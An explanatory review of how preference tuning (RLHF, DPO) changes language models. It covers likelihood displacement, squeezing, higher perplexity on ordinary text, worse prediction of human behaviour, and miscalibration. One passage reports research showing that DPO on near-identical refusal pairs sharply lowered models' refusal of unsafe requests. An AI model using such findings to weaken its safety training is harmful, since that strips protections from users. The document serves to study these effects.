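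The proof needs $H(q)$ and $V$ to be finite, which Tan and colleagues show for all transformer language models. It also needs large samples from the tuned model, which must be the exact optimum for its reward. The result extends to any tuned model if we use the reward constructed from the two models, but that reward includes every change tuning made, good or bad.

The team tested the trade-off by sampling answers to 1,000 prompts from an RLHF-tuned model based on Llama 2 7B. They used 25 sampling settings, which differed in temperature and in how they cut off unlikely tokens, and resampled the answers into 50,000 large collections. Average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93 across the collections. But the rank correlation for single answers was 0.38, so likelier answers tended to get higher rewards.

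The negative correlation depends on the collections coming from different settings. If they had all come from one setting and had the same size, their averages would correlate just as the single answers do. The slope is negative because a higher temperature produced less likely text with a higher average reward. The evidence for the negative correlation therefore depends more on the number of settings, 25, than on the 50,000 data points.

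The theorem is about the likelihood the prior model assigns to the tuned model's text, whereas the dispute over lost capability is about the likelihood the tuned model assigns to human text. Still, the theorem shows that raising reward can lower likelihood without any loss of knowledge, and that $\beta$ determines how much likelihood falls for a given gain in reward.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

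DPO starts from the same optimum. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$. The term $\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the margin between their rewards. This makes DPO practical, because summing over every possible answer to compute $Z(x)$ is infeasible. But the margin does not determine how likely either answer should be.

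Suppose that in the earlier example A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, and C never appears in the preference data. Three very different models then have the same DPO loss:

| Model | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | DPO loss | Perplexity on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.69 | 2.80 |
| C unchanged | 0.740 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.31 | 3.73 |
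| Ideal RLHF solution | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.31 | 4.32 |
| Most probability on C | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.900 | 0.31 | 14.6 |

In the last row, the chosen answer has become less than a fifth as likely as before, and the model now mostly gives an answer that nobody rated. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that this is normal. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many models have the same loss, and some of them give high probability to answers outside the data. When the team trained a small network on a single preference pair, DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the pair. *3D-Properties* (2024) also lists the spread of probability to unseen answers among the typical effects of DPO, along with a drastic drop in the likelihood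 of rejected answers.

### Where the probability goes

During preference tuning, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the preference loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, and *ACPO* (2026) found it in models that take images as well as text, where the likelihood of chosen answers rose briefly, then fell steadily.

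Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They saw both kinds when they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each answer was a single token. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, taken where the drop was largest.

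| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
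| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its perplexity on "Yes", the chosen token, rose from about 1 to about 33. But the probability shifted to tokens such as lowercase "yes", a change a reader would hardly notice. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability shifted to tokens with the opposite meaning.

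A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and a vector for the text so far. DPO training moves the text's vector towards the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, so the more another token's vector points in that direction, the more its score rises. Suppose the first number in a token's vector stands for agreement, and "No" is at (−1, 0.5), "Never" at (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 0.5). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (0.5, 0.5). Its dot product is 0.75 with "Yes" and −0.3 with a lowercase "no" at (−1, 0.4), so training raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "no". This push towards agreement occurs because "Never" is more negative than "No".

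For longer answers, the team devised a score that uses the model's internal states to measure how similar the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are. They ran DPO separately on groups of 512 preference pairs. The higher a group's similarity scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely.

This mattered in a realistic task, in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The training data were pairs of answers that the models had written themselves, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. The experiment didn't test whether the models that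 refused less often could still recognise an unsafe request.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identify another route by which chosen answers can lose probability. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for tokens into probabilities. Pushing down one token lowers its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. The favorite therefore gains most. A single step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, has this effect:

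| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 0.80 | 0.890 |
| Second choice | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| Third choice | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability was already close to zero, so nearly all of the nine percentage points gained by the most likely token came from the two tokens that training was not pushing down. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as often happens when another model or a person wrote it. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, but once the two answers diverge, the two pushes affect predictions that follow different text, so they may not cancel out.

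The pair followed this process in models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen answers and paraphrases of them. But the tokens the model ranked first at each point in the chosen answer became more likely. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers.

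Squeezing would raise perplexity on human text in the same way. People often write a word that is not the model's first choice, and each such word becomes less probable, even if the model still ranks the alternatives in the same order, as in the table. The increase can also be spread very unevenly across tokens. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a significant part of displacement comes from outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

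Squeezing can still make answers worse, since a model that concentrates probability on its most likely outputs may repeat itself. Ren and Sutherland tried to weaken squeezing by including the rejected answers in SFT, which would raise their probability before DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one, with either ChatGPT or Claude 3 as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

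### How far likelihood can fall before answers get worse

Some fall in likelihood is to be expected if the reference model has already trained on the chosen answers. These answers then resemble samples from the reference model, and as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show, the average change in their log-probability is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

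This is the negative of the added loss from the ideal case. It is negative whenever the tuned model differs from the reference model, so chosen answers lose likelihood even if training works as intended.

The team tested how this affects quality by using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They varied $\beta$ and the training method, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the likelihood of the chosen summaries fell, win rates first rose and then declined. With a weak KL penalty, models often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

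Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar peak in general conversation. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters by DPO and two related methods, and measured the average log-probability of the preferred answers in held-out data. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results usually came at middling likelihoods, and neither the highest likelihood for preferred answers nor the widest margin over rejected ones gave the best model. A curve with a single bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, but here it fitted about 25% more closely, which is a sizeable improvement.

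Models with slightly lower likelihood gave more varied answers, which may explain why they did better at first. Shi and colleagues also identified two signs that likelihood has fallen too far:

- The entropy of the ten most probable next tokens starts to fall after a period of rising. The model is now favoring other tokens over those in the preferred answers. With DPO, win rates often turned at about the same time.
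- The ten most probable tokens together lose probability. Sampling then picks unlikely tokens more often, and the model may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

One result supports the view that higher perplexity means lost knowledge. On two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, models that gave preferred answers a higher likelihood also scored higher. Differences in wording don't seem to explain this, because the trend remained when GPT-4o graded the answers in place of a word-matching score. But the study measured likelihood on answers in conversations, not on ordinary documents, and did not check whether better prompts would have recovered the missing facts.

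### When displacement does harm

Displacement is mostly harmless when a prompt has many good answers. There are thousands of ways to write a birthday greeting, so a model that moves away from the one in its training data can easily produce another just as good. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many models at this task. Lambert is more cautious and writes that the exact impact of displacement in practice is not well known.

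Mathematics problems have fewer acceptable answers, so probability that moves away from a correct answer is more likely to go to a wrong one. The product of 17 and 24, for example, can only be 408. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened mathematics and reasoning, and gives the small number of correct answers as a reason displacement can hurt there. Other warning signs of harm are chosen and rejected answers that are nearly alike, rejected answers the model would hardly ever have written, and training that continues after win rates have peaked.

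The size of a drop in likelihood is a poor guide by itself to whether the meaning of the model's answer has changed. In the single-token experiment, the largest drop for Llama-3-8B was from 0.99 to 0.03, and the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". In the smaller drop, from 0.98 to 0.39, some of the probability moved from "Sure" to "No" and "Never".

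## How much worse tuned models predict ordinary text

Only measurement can show how far tuning raises perplexity on ordinary text. The usual starting point is *Predicting vs. Acting*, which in 2024 compared two families of base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo, with assistants built from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and a tuned version of OLMo. The team measured perplexity on nine collections of text:

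| Kind of text | Collections |
|---|---|
| Typical pretraining text | Wikipedia, C4 (web pages), scientific papers |
| Text newer than the models | BBC news, recent scientific papers |
| Instructions with answers | Humpback |
| Conversations with assistants | OASST1, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections |

The tuned models predicted all four kinds of text worse than their base models did. Base models may have memorised parts of Wikipedia, but that can't explain the gap on articles published after the models were finished. The gap on conversations is more surprising, since assistants are made for conversation. A possible reason is that tuning rewards a model for writing good replies, while these collections also contain users' messages and replies of mixed quality.

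The team then trained every model, base and tuned, on more text from each collection. The tuned models still predicted the text worse than the base models, so a little extra training on documents did not close the gap. Because the base models received the same extra training, the experiment does not show whether the tuned models could return to their own level before tuning.

### Ranking the next word

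*Predicting vs. Acting* also tested whether tuned models still rank possible next words as well as they did before tuning. It used the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one and ignores the probabilities themselves. The test text was LAMBADA, a set of short narrative passages whose last word the model has to predict.

| Model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
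|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.41% | 7.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 56.70% | 9.99 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.60% | 6.18 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 66.47% | 8.64 |

Sharpening or flattening all the probabilities together would leave these numbers unchanged, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the difference. Exact matches fell by almost 12 points for the 7B model and about one point for the 70B model. The smaller drop means little because the 70B base model scored slightly below the 7B base model. But the 70B model's wrong guesses rose by about as much as the 7B model's.

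A change in the order of a model's answers doesn't prove that the model has lost information, because a strong enough reward can also move the second most common answer to first place. Dividing out the reward reverses that change. The Shannon Game rules out the simplest harmless explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of a strong reward.

### Text that the model can foresee

Tuned models predict their own writing much better than they predict human text. When Llama 2's tuned versions continued text they had generated themselves, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the average was well below 0.7, on both their own text and human text. On human text, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so when measured by how many tokens had a non-negligible probability.

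To see why those answers are so predictable, the team sampled 100 continuations of each of 80 prompts and aligned them with software that biologists use to compare proteins. The tuned models' answers shared long passages, which the paper calls anchor spans, in the same order. For example, when asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the tuned 70B model repeated nearly the same passages every time and varied the text between them. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt. Base models' answers had no such shared passages, even when the team adjusted the sampling so that short phrases were equally varied in both kinds of model.

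Another experiment used simple classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal states. The base model's states were more useful for predicting the tuned model's text than the tuned model's states were for predicting the base model's text. This fits the idea that tuning concentrates a model on part of what the base model could already write.

### The size of the rise

Newer studies make it possible to quantify the rise. The first two rows below come from *BehaviorBox*, which scored about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and papers. The third row converts results from *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) into perplexity.

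| Tuned model | Perplexity of the base model | Perplexity after tuning | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 9.86 | 13.91 | 0.34 nats per word |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned with DPO | 9.80 | 12.76 | 0.26 nats per word |
| Seed-OSS 36B Instruct | 6.1 | 9.2 | 0.41 nats per token |

These are large changes by the standards of pretraining. Moving from the 7B to the 13B base model of Llama 2 lowers loss on the same text by 0.12 nats, and tuning raised loss by about three times that amount. For OLMo 2, the ratio of the increase from tuning to the reduction from a larger model is a little over two.

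Yuan and co-authors measured prediction through compression. A method called arithmetic coding can store a token that had probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model's log loss, expressed in bits, is the length of the compressed text. Their score divides the space saved by the amount of computation:

$$\text{IC}=\frac{C-L_2+b}{\log_2 N}$$

Here $C$ is the average size of a token's raw text in bits, $L_2$ the log loss in bits per token, $b$ a fixed offset and $N$ the number of arithmetic operations per token. Tuning changes only $L_2$, so multiplying the drop in the score by $\log_2 N$ gives the added loss. For Seed-OSS, an open model from ByteDance, the score fell from 0.17628 to 0.15995 and $\log_2 N$ is 35.9. The loss therefore rose by 0.59 bits per token, from 2.61 to 3.20. On the same text, the losses of the 1B and 8B base models of Llama 3 differ by 0.55 bits per token.

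Post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining) also lowered the score in other model families, with the largest drops in the newest ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute these larger drops to more advanced reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the newest models also differ in their data, supervised tuning and length of training, and the study didn't separate these causes.

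It measured how much sharpening alone raises loss, but only in base models. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3-8B, a base model from Alibaba, from 1 to 0.7 raised its loss from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token without changing how it ranks possible next tokens. So even without any forgetting, a moderate change in confidence can raise loss by about half the rise seen in Seed-OSS.

### The words that tuning makes harder or easier

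*BehaviorBox* looks for the words that account for the rise in perplexity. For each word, it combines a numerical summary of the context with the probabilities that the two models gave the word. A small network then finds groups of similar words that one model predicts better than the other. A language model describes each group in a sentence, and the researchers check the descriptions.

| Comparison | Base model predicts better | Tuned model predicts better |
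|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its Chat version | Library credits in digitised books; double commas in parish registers; words for place and movement | "were" after "if you"; "must"; exclamation marks after emotional statements |
| OLMo 2 7B and its DPO version | "genus" in descriptions of fish; "said" after dialogue; a character called "Very Young Man" | "so much the" before a comparison; "have a word with" |

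The tuned models gained on conversational phrases and common constructions. The Chat version of Llama 2 predicted better than the base model in 17 of the 26 groups, but most of these gains were small. In 14 of the 17 groups, its typical advantage was between 0.16 and 0.72 nats. The other three groups involved tabs and a fragment of web addresses. In the nine groups where the base model predicted better, its typical advantage was between 2.3 and 6.5 nats. An advantage of 6.5 nats means that the base model gave the right word nearly 700 times the probability that the tuned model gave it.

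The biggest of these losses were on library credits, fixed wording that an assistant has no reason to write. A model could assign such wording a lower probability without losing any knowledge of the book that follows. The losses on words for place and movement are harder to dismiss, because those words come from ordinary narrative. *BehaviorBox* doesn't show which kind of word contributes more to the overall rise, because it reports only groups that are coherent and show a clear difference, and different training runs of its network find partly different groups.

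### Faults that could exaggerate the rise

Developers tune assistants on conversations formatted with a chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. A raw newspaper article has no such markers, so it is unlike the text used in tuning. Adding the template also causes a mismatch, because the model then predicts a reply to a user rather than the middle of an article. *Predicting vs. Acting* does not state which format it used.

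If the missing template hurts predictions only at the start of a document, it has a limited effect on the total for a long one. Yuan and colleagues scored 1,023 tokens per document, so the rise in Seed-OSS amounts to about 600 bits per document. If the missing template made each of the first ten tokens a thousand times less likely, it would add about 100 bits, a sixth of the rise. By the end of the first paragraph, the model has enough context to identify the text as an article.

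A fault that recurs at every token could raise perplexity more. For instance, a tuned model might keep assigning probability to an end marker. To explain the whole rise in Seed-OSS, such markers would have to take a third of the probability at every token, which is hard to believe for text in mid-sentence. Format faults can affect results on LAMBADA's passages and single chat messages more than results on long documents, because the passages and messages are much shorter.

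Another possible fault is a missing start token. Many models are trained with this special token at the beginning of every text, and some predict badly without it. Leaving it out distorts the comparison if it affects the base and tuned models differently. Yuan and colleagues didn't score the first token of each text, because there is nothing before it to predict it from, but this doesn't make up for a missing start token. *Predicting vs. Acting* gives no details about the start token either.

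Some developers mix instructions and answers into pretraining, so the base models may not have been trained only on ordinary documents. This data helps a base model predict conversations, which widens its lead over the tuned model on chat text. The effect on ordinary documents seems tiny. ByteDance released a version of the Seed-OSS base model trained without synthetic instruction data, and its compression score was 0.17633, against 0.17628 for the standard version. That difference is about 0.002 bits per token, compared with 0.59 for post-training.

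None of these faults seems large enough to account for the whole rise. But each comparison is between a base model and a finished assistant, which has usually gone through SFT and sometimes training in step-by-step reasoning as well as preference tuning. The measurements therefore show the combined effect of this training on text prediction, not how much of it comes from RLHF or DPO.

### Predicting what people choose

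Some users need a model that predicts people, including their mistakes. A psychologist may want to try out an experiment on simulated participants, or a government may want to forecast how the public will respond to a policy. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured this ability on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants see words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for made-up ones. The model reads the whole session, but only its predictions of the participant's responses count towards the loss.

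Post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted these responses worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The team expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The average was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small but consistent, and in the Qwen family they grew from one generation to the next:

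| Generation | Average effect of instruction tuning ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. A developer could therefore see steady progress in pretraining even though the finished assistants gained less from it.

Binz and colleagues found that tuning also lowered the models' accuracy. Greater certainty alone can't explain this, because it would have left their most probable response unchanged. The effects were largest in experiments on reasoning and language, and the team suggests that reasoning training overwrites the human errors that base models reproduce.

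A tuned model could become worse at predicting people's answers because it has become better at the task itself. Suppose that 60% of participants fall for a trick question and the base model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6. Its loss is 0.67 nats, and its top guess matches 60% of the participants. A tuned model that has learned to solve the question gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is higher, at 1.42 nats, and its top guess matches only 40% of the participants.

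On Psych-201, the tuned models predicted even worse with their chat templates than without them, so format does not explain the results. The main comparison therefore leaves the templates out, which gives the tuned models their better score.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, controlled for format more thoroughly. They compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. At each decision, they took each model's probabilities for the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to one. This removes any loss from a model tending to write something else first. They then correlated the predicted probabilities with what people did. The table shows in how many pairs the base model had the higher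 correlation and in how many the tuned model did. It leaves out pairs in which either model rarely gave a valid choice or both predicted poorly.

| Decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games of several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

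In the first row, where each model received its usual format, base models won by almost ten to one. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's template. Base models led in all three comparisons, so the format affects only the size of their lead.

The lower rows are harder to reconcile with general damage, which should make tuned models worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. In games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favors, and tuned models predict this less well than base models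 do. The pattern is strong evidence against uniform forgetting, but tuned models may still have lost something more specific, such as knowledge of how a grudge develops over ten rounds.

Token probabilities may also understate what tuned models can predict. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on how well they predict the spread of a group's answers to multiple-choice questions. It took base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages in words, because tuned models did much better that way. Its score is 0 for predictions no better than giving every option equal probability and 100 for a perfect match.

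Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the tuned versions generally did better. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but lowered them on the most divisive questions. The base and tuned models answered in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning on their probabilities. It does show that a model can have poor token probabilities for human answers and still give the distribution of those answers when prompted.

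### Whether predicting and acting must conflict

*Predicting vs. Acting* argues that no model of fixed capacity can be best at both predicting text and acting. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing an answer, a 500-token answer stays on course only 61% of the time. Human writing is full of turns that nobody could foresee. A good predictor has to preserve all of that uncertainty, but a model that reproduced such turns as often as people do could hardly plan its own text. A model that acts well should therefore keep to passages whose continuation it can foresee, such as the anchor spans.

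Spreading probability and concentrating it conflict for any single prompt, because a model has only one distribution over what comes next. But nothing in the argument shows why a model could not spread its probability when continuing an article and concentrate it when answering a user's question. Whether a network has enough capacity to do both is an empirical question, which the paper explores without proving that capacity is insufficient.

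Later evidence suggests that capacity is not the main constraint. If it were, larger models should lose less, but Shapira and colleagues found that they lost more in bargaining. The base model's typical lead in correlation grew from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Developers may tune larger models more heavily, so the trend isn't decisive. But tuned models succeeded at stating percentages in *SimBench*, which shows that one network can both answer as an assistant and describe how varied people's answers are, at least for short questions.

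A simpler explanation is that ordinary tuning doesn't reward models for predicting human text. Training that does reward this can improve their predictions. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier collection of experiments. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, with an average effect of 0.28. Centaur wasn't also trained to be a good assistant, so it doesn't show that one model can excel at both. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to attempting both with a variant of RLHF that adds a reward for predicting pretraining documents.

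Developers can also avoid the conflict by using separate models. Many test their assistants on simulated users, usually by instructing another assistant to play the user. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), such simulators are too cooperative and word their messages too neatly. The team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the user's side of conversations, and used perplexity on real users' messages to check how closely it matched them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes a more practical test, which is to train assistants with different simulators and have real people judge which assistant works better.

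## Overconfidence or lost information

A tuned model can have a higher log loss on ordinary text because its probabilities are too extreme, so its wrong predictions add more to the loss than they should. A simple rescaling of the probabilities can correct this overconfidence. The loss can also rise because the model is worse at separating likely words from unlikely ones. Its predictions then contain less information about the text, and rescaling cannot restore the lost information.

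### Splitting log loss into calibration and refinement

Let $q$ be a model's prediction, a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Let $c$ be the frequencies with which those outcomes occur across all the cases where the model predicts $q$. Expected log loss is then the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(c)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

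*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the calibration error is the loss that the best possible correction of the predictions would remove. The correction may be any function that turns one list of probabilities into another. The refinement error is the remaining loss, which includes the text's own entropy and the loss due to any information the predictions don't capture. Tuning doesn't change the held-out text, so a rise in refinement error means that the predictions have become less informative.

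Imagine three models that answer questions with two options, each right equally often whichever option it picks:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error (nats) | Refinement error (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, overconfident | 80% | 99% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| Well informed, calibrated | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Poorly informed, calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 | 1.96 |

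The overconfident model is right far more often than the poorly informed one, but its perplexity is much higher, and even exceeds the perplexity of 2 that comes from giving both options 50%. A model with 80% accuracy has higher perplexity than the poorly informed model once its confidence passes about 96%.

Calibration and refinement can also move in different directions during training. When Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier, the refinement error reached its lowest point after the total loss began to rise. Growing overconfidence may explain why InstructGPT's loss on held-out answers rose during SFT while human ratings improved.

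### What a single temperature can repair

The most popular correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$q_T(i)=\frac{q(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j q(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. To calibrate a model, engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples with known outcomes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this temperature is easy to find, because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and normally has a single minimum. In the example, a temperature of 3.3 lowers the overconfident model's 99% probabilities to 80% and its perplexity from 2.53 to 1.65. The poorly informed model doesn't improve, because its best temperature is already 1.

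Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options, and anyone who knows the temperature can undo the scaling. The scaled predictions therefore contain the same information as the originals. For two-way decisions, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes that any improvement in log loss must come from calibration, since refinement stays the same.

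A single temperature can undo a uniform stretch of confidence, but not a shift that differs by content. Suppose that a model is right on 80% of questions about both history and law, and that tuning makes it overconfident only about law:

| Model | Confidence on history | Confidence on law | Perplexity on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| After tuning | 80% | 99% | 2.04 |
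| After tuning, best single temperature (2.6) | 63% | 85% | 1.72 |

The best single temperature leaves the model underconfident about history and still overconfident about law, so the perplexity stays above its original level even though the model has lost no information about either subject.

Real models show the same limit. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measured how far a Llama model's answer distributions were from the target distributions. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, and using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. The separate temperatures were fitted to the target answers, so they show how much the needed correction varies between questions but are not a practical fix.

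*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that adjusting the temperature, even separately for each question, cannot move up an answer that the model ranks too low. In its tests, fine-tuning gave better results on ten of twelve models than using the best temperature for each prompt. High temperatures also make nonsense more likely, because they raise the probability of unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 3, no model gave valid outputs more than 30% of the time.

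### Why base models should be well calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. For each question, they sample 50 answers, group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the largest group is correct 70% of the time.

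They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of a certain simple kind would lower its loss. The correction multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$ and rescales, where $\tau$ may depend on the confidence. Take all questions with confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share on which the largest group is correct. The correction changes the expected loss by

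$$\Delta L(\tau)=\ln\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\tau$$

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, and $-a\tau$ comes from the questions whose correct answer is in the largest group. The slope of this function at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope is positive, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no other $\tau$ gives a lower loss. For a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the best correction lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.02 nats.

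Pretraining minimises log loss, so a base model should already have learned any such correction that is easy for its network to learn. This is an assumption, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker versions of it. It is also limited, because to adjust the probability of a whole group of answers from the first token onwards, the network must represent how likely that group is before it has generated anything. That is plausible for a trivia question, but less so for a long calculation whose result emerges only at the end.

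The theory does not predict calibration after RLHF or DPO, because neither trains the model to minimise log loss on correct answers. The team tested its predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

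To separate the stages of tuning, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT still uses log loss, and suggests that preference tuning caused the miscalibration in this lineage.

SFT can damage calibration too, especially when it covers familiar material. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on question sets that differed in the share it could already answer. Calibration was worse when that share was larger. On familiar material, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. Their remedy discourages high confidence only on examples the model has already mastered. Across seven tasks, it reduced Llama 3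 8B's calibration error by 57% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Calibration before and after tuning

Developers noticed early that preference tuning can worsen calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic found that RLHF made their well-calibrated base models less calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that adjusting the temperature largely fixed this. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also described a well-calibrated base model that became less calibrated after post-training.

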